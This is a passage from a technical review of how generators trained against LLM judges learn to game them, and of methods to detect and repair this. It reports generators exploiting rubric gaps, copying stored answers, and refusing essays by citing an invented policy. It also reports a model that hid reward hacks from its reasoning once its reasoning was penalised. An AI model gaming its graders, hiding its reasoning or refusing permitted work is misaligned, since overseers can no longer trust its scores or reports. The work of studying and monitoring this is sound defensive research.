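where *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* is 1 if the answer meets it. The method always keeps at least three criteria, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

All the answers to a question in one training step share the same selection of criteria, called a mask. In the coat rubric, candidate A scores 0.3 with all four criteria included. It scores 0.6 without the most heavily weighted criterion, which is about taking the rise from the reduced price, and about 0.13 without the one about clear explanation. If each candidate had its own mask, differences in reward would partly come from the masks, and GRPO would train on that noise.

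Dropout doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average before GRPO rescales the rewards, but it adds noise, especially to answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, also graded the models' answers to questions outside the training set, which gave a reference score. In the medical run without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72 per cent. The table compares the peak reference score with the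 average late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
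| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 7 points but only slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science model still lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In all six rows, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford to run a reference judge to find the peak.

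The smaller gains may be chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers ran only one dropout setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2, three points above the baseline, and the second scored 23.1, level with the baseline. The larger gains in science are more convincing, but they also need repeating.

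The share of criteria dropped also matters. In the largest medical model, dropping 60 per cent gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, scored even lower, at 27.0.

Dropout is weaker when a rubric states the same requirement several times. If three criteria all reward a clear layout and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. However, the 2.8-point difference is from a comparison with the weaker of two repeated medical runs of ordinary dropout, and the stronger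 run beat Block Dropout.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout leaves a missing criterion missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such omissions before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, uses several LLM agents in a loop:

1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. One judge checks that the response really gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is there and matters.
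3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent approves the changes.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. On the coat problem, candidate B would be a successful attack because it earned full marks with a final answer of 76. The repair would add a criterion for correct arithmetic.

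Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best competing method and 70.1 for rubrics written in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed response, accuracy was 71.7 per cent, and on two of the nine test sets it fell below that of the unrepaired rubrics. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain didn't come from simply adding criteria.

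Three generators were then trained on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest generator, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent, against 22.8 for the best competing method. The lead remained after correction for length and formatting, which suggests the generators had not simply learned to pad their answers.

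This is only indirect evidence about gaming. GPT-4.1 graded these benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues showed that a trained generator can fool it. The paper also doesn't compare the training reward with an independent score during a run, which would show whether repaired rubrics delay when the two diverge. Since an LLM has to confirm each defect, the repairs can't cover defects the LLM doesn't recognise.

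## Detecting exploitation while the loop runs

Repaired rubrics and stronger judges still leave errors that a generator can exploit, so a developer also needs to detect when the generator is exploiting one. The main warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising while a measure that the loop can't influence stays flat or falls. That measure can come from a reference judge, a hidden anchor or human labels.

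### A monitoring procedure

1. Before the first round, set aside a few hundred tasks that the generator will never train on. Grade the starting generator's answers with both the loop's judge and the independent evidence, and record the difference.
2. At regular checkpoints, save the generator and have it answer the same tasks again. Log both scores, the average length of the answers, the number of missing or unreadable verdicts, and the version of the judge. Keep the highest-scoring answers.
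3. Raise an alarm if the proxy score rises over two or three checkpoints in a row while the independent score does not, or if missing verdicts suddenly become common.
4. After an alarm, pause the loop and read the answers that only the loop's judge liked. If they share a suspicious feature, count how often it appeared at earlier checkpoints.
5. Roll back to the last checkpoint before the feature began to spread, which may be well before the alarm.
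6. Repair whatever failed, whether that was the judge, the rubric, a label or the software. Before restarting, check that the repaired judge rejects the gamed answers and still accepts good ones.

Waiting for several checkpoints avoids some false alarms. With 300 pass-or-fail tasks, sampling error alone can shift a pass rate by almost 6 points in either direction.

In this invented example, two runs start from the same generator and reach the same proxy score.

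| | Loop's judge | Reference judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Run 1, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Run 2, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The reference judge gives lower scores throughout, but in run 1 its scores rise as much as the loop judge's. Only run 2 should raise an alarm. The Rubric Dropout runs looked like run 2, with the weaker judge's score still rising after the stronger judge's had peaked.

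A constant difference can result from the scoring rule alone. The reference panel of Mahmoud and colleagues credits a criterion only if all three members accept it, so its reward tends to be lower than any one member's. But the starting difference can also come from real errors, as with the Gemma judge that passed far too many answers before training began. The audit before the run is needed to determine which explanation applies.

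A constant difference between the training judge's and reference judge's scores does not prove that a run is free of exploitation. The generator that refused to write essays, citing an invented policy, raised its scores from both judges. A person should therefore read a few high-scoring answers at every checkpoint, even when there is no alarm.

### The exploitation rate

An average score combines what the generator could already do with what it has just learned. The exploitation rate, which Mahmoud and colleagues introduced, covers only the recent changes. They compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but marked it as unmet at the previous one. Then

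exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria at an early checkpoint, and all three panel members reject 39 of them. The exploitation rate is then 39 per cent. If all three members reject 65 of another 100 newly credited criteria at a later checkpoint, the rate has risen to 65 per cent.

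These were the actual rates at the start and end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. In science, the rate rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The two larger generators also started near 39 per cent against the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

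The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on borderline criteria will newly credit some of them by chance, so the rate will be above zero even for a generator that has not learned to exploit the judge.

The rate can also rise either because the generator is collecting more false credits or because it is making fewer real gains. If the number of false credits stayed at 39 while the other new credits fell from 61 to 21, the rate would rise from 39 to 65 per cent (39 of 60). Both causes are reasons to consider stopping, but only the first suggests that there is a new trick to look for. A developer should therefore log the two counts as well as the rate.

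The measure is expensive because three frontier models have to grade 300 answers at each checkpoint, or about 17,000 gradings over a run of 475 steps. The rate counts a credit only when all three panel members reject it, which makes it a cautious estimate, but it misses errors that all three share. The panel's unanimous rejections matched experts' judgments only about as well as a single member's verdicts did. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the rate would vary between runs.

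### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a much cheaper measure that needs no outside judge. It uses the probabilities that the generator itself assigns to text, and compares how the generator writes with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint:

1. Put the rubric for each question in the generator's instructions and sample ten answers.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the generator assigns to each answer with the rubric still in its instructions.
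3. Remove the rubric and compute the average log-probability of the same answer again.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

The result is the self-internalisation gap. It is normally negative, because the answers are less probable without the instructions that produced them. Suppose a typical token has probability 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is then ln 0.45 − ln 0.60 = −0.29. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09, which means the generator now writes more like it does with the rubric even when the rubric is absent.

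This is useful because the answers written with the rubric are good by the panel's standards. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the generator's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. As long as training teaches the generator to do what the rubric asks, its ordinary answers should become more like those written with the rubric. There is no reason to expect this if the generator is learning a trick that works only on the training judge.

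In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. This is weak evidence that the gap tracks the turning point, because any two curves that climb steeply and then level off will be highly correlated, even if one misses that point. The timing is more relevant, and in every run the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint each time, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

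With the weak judge in medicine, the gap and the panel's reward peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter generator and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion one, the gap peaked at step 325 and the reward at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for following the training judge. The benefit in reward was therefore small, though the 7-billion run could have stopped after about half its steps.

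Answer length does not explain the pattern. Answers grew longer during training, which could have closed the gap without any improvement, but they grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The measure can't detect faults in the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel mostly preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric. The developer also needs access to the generator's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A judge that gives one overall score has no rubric to insert, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a substitute.

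### Testing a detector on known cases

An alarm's timing is hard to judge when nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang and colleagues address this with CHERRL, where they planted a known bias by adding a bonus to the reward. They date the start of gaming to the first step at which the bonus adds at least a set amount to the average reward and the planted feature appears in at least a set share of the top-scoring answers. The exact step depends on these minimums, so they tried 12 combinations. The onset in the table is the most frequent result, and the range covers all 12.

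| Planted feature and task | Onset (step) | Range | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health advice | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Chosen words, health advice | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Chosen words, instruction following | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Fixed format, instruction following | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Self-praise, health advice | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

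The table leaves out the two runs in which the generator never exploited the bonus.

Weaker biases took longer to emerge. For the chosen words in health advice, gaming began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Many natural biases are probably weaker still, so monitoring has to continue for the whole run.

The detector is an LLM agent that reads the training log, which includes the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the score without the bonus. It compares early and late answers, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears at steps in between, and then searches more closely where the count begins to rise. Four of its six estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. A general coding agent using the same language model missed the ranges by a total of 80 steps, compared with 11 for the detector.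 Each analysis cost about five cents.

The estimate for the fixed format counts as correct only because the range is 142 steps wide. It was 82 steps later than the onset, so a developer who rolled back to just before the estimated step would have kept a generator that had already learned the exploit.

A more serious limitation is that the detector worked on finished runs. It could use late answers, in which the trick was obvious, to find the same trick in earlier ones. A live monitor has only the log up to the current step. A developer could rerun the detector every 50 steps, but Wang and colleagues did not test how soon it would detect exploitation.

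They also report no false-alarm rate, because they tested the detector only on the six runs with gaming. The two runs without gaming would have been an obvious first test, though far too few to estimate a rate. A detector that raised an alarm on every run could have scored well on this test if it chose a plausible step.

The detector was less reliable at identifying what was being exploited than when the exploitation began. In health advice, it mistook a planted bias toward certain words for a bias toward longer answers, although the evidence it cited included the planted phrase "feel free". A developer who accepted that diagnosis might have added a length penalty and left the real bias in place.

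Human reviewers can use the same search method. In an early trial, an agent that compared little more than the first and last checkpoints recognised the gaming but estimated that it began at step 631, although it had begun at step 116. Checking a few steps in the middle would have made the estimate much more accurate.

### Mechanical gates on each change

In prompt optimisation, each round makes a few readable edits, so a program can check them before they take effect. Wahi describes a system that puts every proposed edit through three gates:

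1. A program rejects the edit if it adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions, although it allows more for an approved restructuring. It also rejects text that tells the agent to open files, browse or run commands, and any edit that breaks the prompt or changes its output format.
2. A language model grades the edit for problems that a program can't recognise, such as a rule that only memorises one training case.
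3. The system applies the edit, reruns the training cases, and keeps the new prompt only if the pass rate has not fallen.

The optimiser can revise a rejected edit up to three times before the system restores the last good prompt. The language model can't overrule the program's rejection, however persuasive the edit looks.

Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of test cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

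| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to use files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The language model had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that took a suite from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence for rerunning the cases instead of trusting a reading of the edit. But Wahi is too generous in describing all 13 as bad changes averted. In the two with too many examples, the optimiser had followed its written instructions, which allowed three examples while the program allowed one.

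These gates offer little protection against judge gaming. The instruction to open every rationale with a stock passage contained no forbidden text and raised the pass rate, so neither the program nor the rerun could catch it. Only the language model might have rejected it, but that model can be gamed too, and each revision gives the optimiser more information about what it accepts. The scan for forbidden instructions detects only listed phrasings, and Wahi does not report how many bad edits got through.

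### Frozen holdouts

Wahi also splits each sufficiently large suite at the start into training cases and a frozen holdout. The optimiser has no access to the held-out cases or to information about which ones failed. The system raises a warning when the training pass rate rises but the holdout pass rate does not.

On the largest suite, the training pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the holdout pass rate by 10.5, which Wahi considers unlikely to be coincidence. But the holdout had 19 cases, so its rise was a net gain of two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case. The other holdouts had only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout.

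Holdouts this small also give false warnings. If a helpful edit gives each held-out case a 10 per cent chance of changing from a fail to a pass, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five cases changes, which triggers a false warning. The chance falls to 14 per cent with 19 cases and to under 1 per cent with 50.

A larger holdout would not detect judge gaming if the same judge graded it. The stock passage would raise the judge's scores as much on new contracts as on old ones, so the two pass rates would rise together. In the largest suite, an LLM judge graded both parts, so the parallel rise shows that the optimiser had not merely memorised the training cases, but it can't rule out gaming. To detect gaming, the developer has to grade the holdout with labels or a judge that the loop doesn't use.

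### Canary cases

A canary is a test case that no agent can pass honestly, so a pass is evidence of cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident when a faulty test case about a full stop exposed an agent that had scored 47 out of 47 by copying. Across six suites, runs with access to stored answers scored 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

A developer could turn the coat problem into a canary by storing a wrong answer, 91 euros, as the expected one. A generator that solves the problem correctly would answer 75, and one that answered 91 would almost certainly have seen the key. Storing 80 would be a mistake, because a generator can reach that answer through an ordinary error. The alarm also has to block the candidate automatically, because otherwise the match would count in the candidate's favour.

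Canaries can detect copying even when nobody knows how the answers leaked. They fail if an agent copies most answers but happens to get the canary wrong, or learns to avoid it. They also require stored answers, so this kind of canary is of little use with a reference-free judge. A developer could instead ask for a summary of an attachment that doesn't exist. The generator should report that the attachment is missing. If it invents a summary and the judge approves it, the test has exposed a flaw in the judge too. This would test the generator and judge together, but only for that kind of failure.

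### Reading the generator's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes explicitly describes a shortcut the model is taking. It is therefore worth logging, though it is an incomplete record. Wang and colleagues tested a monitor that read the reasoning and answers for 48 examples per run, three from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. Because the monitor saw so few examples and could not choose which ones to read, this is a weak test of what a more thorough reader could find.

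A model's written reasoning becomes less informative if training penalises what it contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

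Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), explains that the 61 per cent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start (112 of them silent), there were 1,260 at the end (about 459 of them silent).

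In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the training signal, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the idea that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, although the run was small and was not part of training any production model.

A developer should therefore keep the model's reasoning out of the reward and hide it from any judge whose score the loop optimises. Reading the reasoning separately is still useful, since it revealed nearly two-thirds of the model's hacks even at the end of the penalised run. But a developer who restarts a run after every alarm and keeps the first version that raises none is also selecting for hacks that don't appear in the reasoning. Repairing the judge before each restart reduces this risk, because the next run then has fewer flaws to exploit.

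## Changing the judge as the generator changes

Repairing a judge during a run changes what the loop optimises. Some systems update the judge every few rounds, while others keep the same one throughout.

A frozen judge keeps scores comparable between rounds but gives the generator a fixed target. An updated judge can learn to reject outputs that game it in a new way. But if it learns from the generator's outputs without outside labels, the two can drift together, so that the judge increasingly prefers whatever the generator writes.

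### Where a frozen judge leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where a generator ends up after repeated selection by a frozen judge in a simple case. The generator is a linear regression with coefficients θ. In each round it produces synthetic data, a verifier acting as the judge accepts or rejects each point, and the generator refits to the accepted points alone. The verifier has its own coefficients, θ_c, and accepts points close enough to what they predict. Its bias is the distance between θ_c and the true coefficients.

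Yi and colleagues prove that after *k* rounds

expected squared distance from θ_c ≤ ρ²ᵏ × starting squared distance + sampling noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the generator converges to the verifier's belief, whether or not it is true. A stricter verifier changes the speed but not the destination.

Suppose a generator estimates a price whose true value is 75 euros, the verifier's own estimate is 78, and each round halves the gap between the generator's estimate and 78.

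| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 60 | 69 | 73.5 | 75.75 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78 |
| Error | 15 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3 |

The estimate improves for three rounds, then gets worse. It still ends closer to the truth than it began, because the verifier's bias is smaller than the generator's starting error. If the generator had started at 74, the estimate would have ended farther from the truth than it began.

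In an experiment with a generator of handwritten digits, a strong verifier produced large early gains that levelled off, while weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or a decline. Gains also levelled off in a test on news summaries, but the verifier compared each summary with a reference, so the experiment did not test a biased LLM judge. The theorem assumes a linear model and a single true answer, so it is only an analogy for LLM loops, but it suggests that an update has to move the judge's belief closer to the truth.

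### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding models in 2024, partly to avoid the limits of a frozen judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, selected because their scores agreed with people's rankings. After that, they built the preference data from the model's own judgments.

Over three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

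In later attempts, the gains soon stopped. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that with an LLM judge, one model's win rate rose from 20.3 to 21.8 per cent, then fell to 16.9 per cent in the third iteration. Reusing the same prompts in each iteration may have contributed to the fall. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-checking ran out at a similar rate in models of different sizes, so using a larger model may not delay the problem.

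*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the early success of self-rewarding. A model that rewards its own high-confidence outputs converges quickly to a stable state, which lets it recover from a poor start. But stability doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer would reward that answer too.

### Judges trained inside the loop

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, update the judge with pairs of answers whose order should be known from how the system produced them. A challenger model writes tasks that the solver finds difficult, and the solver learns to score well on them. The judge then trains on two kinds of pair:

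- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from separately solved subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer, because the subtasks should be easier.

The labels don't depend on the judge's current verdicts, but they can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in training, agreed with 87.9 per cent of the solver–challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66 per cent later. Its agreement with the labels for assembled answers started at 21.1 per cent, passed 50 per cent in the fourth iteration, and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. If both kinds of pair were equally common, Claude agreed with about 55 per cent of the first iteration's labels overall, close to the 50 per cent expected if the labels were random.

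Updating the judge nevertheless seems to have helped. The table gives average benchmark scores for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Before training | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| 3 open-ended benchmarks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen judge produced about 80 per cent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. It levelled off after three iterations, while the run with an updated judge was still improving after ten. The checkable benchmarks provide independent evidence of improvement. The open-ended gains are less certain because LLMs graded those benchmarks, and AlpacaEval alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run, which a developer without such benchmarks couldn't do.

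"Zero data" in the paper's title applies only to the loop. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data, which gave it some connection to outside opinion. After that, it was trained only on the assumed order of the pairs. It could have learned something superficial, such as a preference for the style of assembled answers, but it also improved on an independent test of reward models.

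In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote questions, answered them and judged both. The judge's reward depended only on whether its score was in the right format. A judge that gave every answer a correctly formatted 10 out of 10 would therefore earn the full reward, and nothing outside the loop would correct it.

Even so, the average score across 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 without any real-world questions, and to 59.9 with 967 unlabelled ones. These gains are fairly credible because the benchmarks have known answers. A strong LLM compared the model's answers with the correct ones for most benchmarks, and code benchmarks used their own tests.

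The results don't show that the judge became more accurate. The average fell from 59.9 to 57.2 with judge training switched off, but the judge shared its weights with the other two roles, so it still changed whenever they trained. The comparison therefore didn't test a frozen judge.

### Learning from labels, then freezing the judge

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) use outside evidence to develop the judge before the loop begins. Their judge is a program that extracts evidence from the record of an agent's actions, asks an LLM to assess it, and adjusts the resulting score. They evolved this program on simulated clothing purchases with known rewards and chose the version with the smallest error on separate validation tasks. They then froze it and used it to evolve agents that shop for other products. The true rewards for those products remained hidden until the evolution was over.

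The table shows the results on new shopping tasks, averaged over five runs that each started from an unevolved agent.

| What guided the evolution | Average reward | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge evolved on clothing tasks | 0.79 | 50.6% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| The code-writing model's own scores | 0.63 | 24.8% |

In all five runs, the evolved judge picked the best agent the search had produced, so there was no sign that the search had exploited the judge's errors. Its advantage was smaller when the agent had already been tuned on clothing, with a reward of 0.70 against 0.67 for the fixed rubric. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can transfer to new tasks under the same standard, but it doesn't test a change of standard, because the shop scores all products by the same rule.

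### Double Ratchet

Zhang and colleagues, in *Who Grades the Grader?*, keep some outside evidence in use while the judge changes. Their system, Double Ratchet, evolves an evaluation metric alongside the skills that an agent uses:

1. It builds the metric from small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. In a report, for example, one might look for figures without a source.
2. It searches for combinations of detectors that agree with a reference set of just ten anchored items.
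3. It uses consensus over unlabelled outputs to restrain the search.
4. It audits the metric against a held-out anchor that the search never reads.
5. It uses the metric to decide which skills to create, revise or retire.

The extra checks matter because ten items are very few. If the labels were pass or fail, a metric that guessed at random would match all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a search through thousands of combinations could find several that matched by luck.

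Zhang and colleagues tested the system on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. It produced 88 to 110 per cent of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with ground truth or, where there was none, with the best available rubric. The evidence is weaker for reports, since a rubric can be gamed.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor guards, the metric collapsed and detected nothing useful. This is plausibly because detectors that never find a defect always agree with one another, so consensus alone can't rule them out.

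The evolved skills gamed the report rubric. An independent judge outside the loop caught the problem, and a single detector was enough to fix it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the evolved reports to the earlier ones in 77 per cent of the pairs where it chose a winner. The repair shows why it helps to build a metric from small parts, since a developer can fix one part without retraining a whole judge. But the final judge was also an LLM, so the 77 per cent doesn't establish that readers would prefer the new reports.

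*SkillLift* (2026) also uses outside evidence to limit changes to the judge. It revises a rubric only when the rubric's ranking of skills disagrees too much with a small number of true scores. The reviser may add only criteria that a judge can check in the skill's text, so it cannot write the expected answers into the rubric. CoEvoSkills makes its tests harder only after a failure on the hidden tests.

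### Replacing the judge between epochs

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves agents that edit their own code. The system divides the search into epochs, and one judge grades everything within an epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them on a fixed anchor with human or objective labels. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it beats that judge on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge, and the new judge re-scores old outputs as the search needs them. Only the anchor makes results from different epochs comparable.

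To avoid promoting a lucky rival, the system compares the low end of each judge's plausible accuracy range. At the 5th percentile, a rival that got 9 of 10 items right would score about 0.64, while a current judge that got 160 of 200 right would score about 0.75 and keep its place.

Iacob and colleagues had AI agents write scientific papers and other agents review them. A reviewer from the comparison system, which doesn't replace its judges, accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded competing reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of each kind. Equal rates don't prove that it was fair, because nobody had established how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance.

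In their results on mathematical proofs, the measured gain depended on the choice of graders. Proofs from the evolved system averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed one, but one of the three graders came from the evolved system's own search. Without that grader, the evolved system scored 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08. The coding results are more reliable because the benchmark's own tests measured them. The agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 75.0 for the comparison system.

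### When people change their criteria

Human labels used as an anchor can also go out of date. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a program that picks out well-known names in tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes candidate checks as code or as prompts for a judge, and selects those that best match the user's grades.

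As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones they used. The paper calls this criteria drift. Several went back to change earlier grades. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria and found this useful, and one of them discovered rules that the program's instructions had left out. Another participant said that users should have to look at 20 examples first. The criteria changed within sessions of little more than an hour, but the study does not show how much they change over months.

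A developer can check for this drift by mixing 30 previously accepted items, unmarked, into each new labelling session. If reviewers now reject eight of them, the developer should update the old labels before blaming the judge. The reviewers may have a clearer idea of what they want, or they may have grown used to the generator's style. Someone who hasn't read the loop's outputs can help the developer tell which.

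### When a provider updates the judge

Even a developer who wants to keep a judge frozen may have to change it when the provider releases a new version. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In their design, a stronger judge can check uncertain verdicts, but the loop accepts confident ones without that check.

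Re-scoring 4,324 fixed items with the new version of the judge cost 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 per cent of verdicts, depending on the dataset. But of 267 harmful responses in one dataset, the old version had confidently passed 30 as safe, and the new one passed 29. The human labels revealed this shared weakness, which comparing the two versions only with each other would have missed.

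High agreement can also hide a new flaw that a generator could learn to exploit. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both the training test and the checks on fixed items with the new version. If a different judge replaces the old one, they recommend repeating the whole validation, including a human audit.

They also kept their old confidence threshold of 0.93 because it still met their accuracy requirement. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items, and would have let more verdicts through unchecked.

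### Re-scoring an archive before switching

In this invented example, a developer replaces the judge after round 10.

| Outputs from | Old judge accepts | New judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 45% |
| Round 10 | 80% | 55% |

The logged pass rate would fall from 80 to 55 per cent, as though the generator had got worse. Re-scoring the round 1 outputs with the new judge shows that this judge is stricter and that, by its standard, the generator has improved by 10 points. Human labels are still needed to establish which judge is more accurate.

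A developer can make the switch as follows:

1. Keep a fixed archive of a few hundred outputs from different rounds, including good answers and any known to have gamed an earlier judge. Have people label a random sample from each round, or use known answers where they exist. Don't use the archive to train or tune either judge.
2. Score the whole archive with both judges, using the exact prompts and settings of the loop. Run each judge twice to see how much its verdicts vary by chance.
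3. Compare both judges with the labels, round by round, and report false-positive and true-positive rates separately. *SkillCoach* (2026) offers a model for this kind of test, in which an old and a revised rubric faced the same 50 held-out cases and the same human-made reference.
4. Have people label a sample of the outputs on which the judges disagree, without knowing which judge accepted them. Analyse these labels separately, because disagreements are not a random sample.
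5. Switch only if the new judge does better on the random sample and still rejects the known gamed answers. Make the change between rounds, so that the same judge scores all the candidates competing with one another.
6. Re-score every surviving candidate and discard its old score. Otherwise, candidates that benefited from a lenient old judge could keep beating better ones.
7. Run a short trial with the new judge and check the results against independent evidence. The archive can't contain the outputs that the generator will learn to write for the new judge.

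## Estimating real quality from a small set of human labels

When the selection rounds end, a developer may have judge scores for thousands of outputs but enough money for only a few hundred human labels. The developer can use the labels to correct the judge's pass rate, or estimate quality from the labels alone. A weak judge's scores barely improve the estimate.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier pass-rate equation for the share of correct outputs gives

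true rate = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For example, the judge in the first section accepted 60 of 100 answers, with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.40, which was the real share of correct answers.

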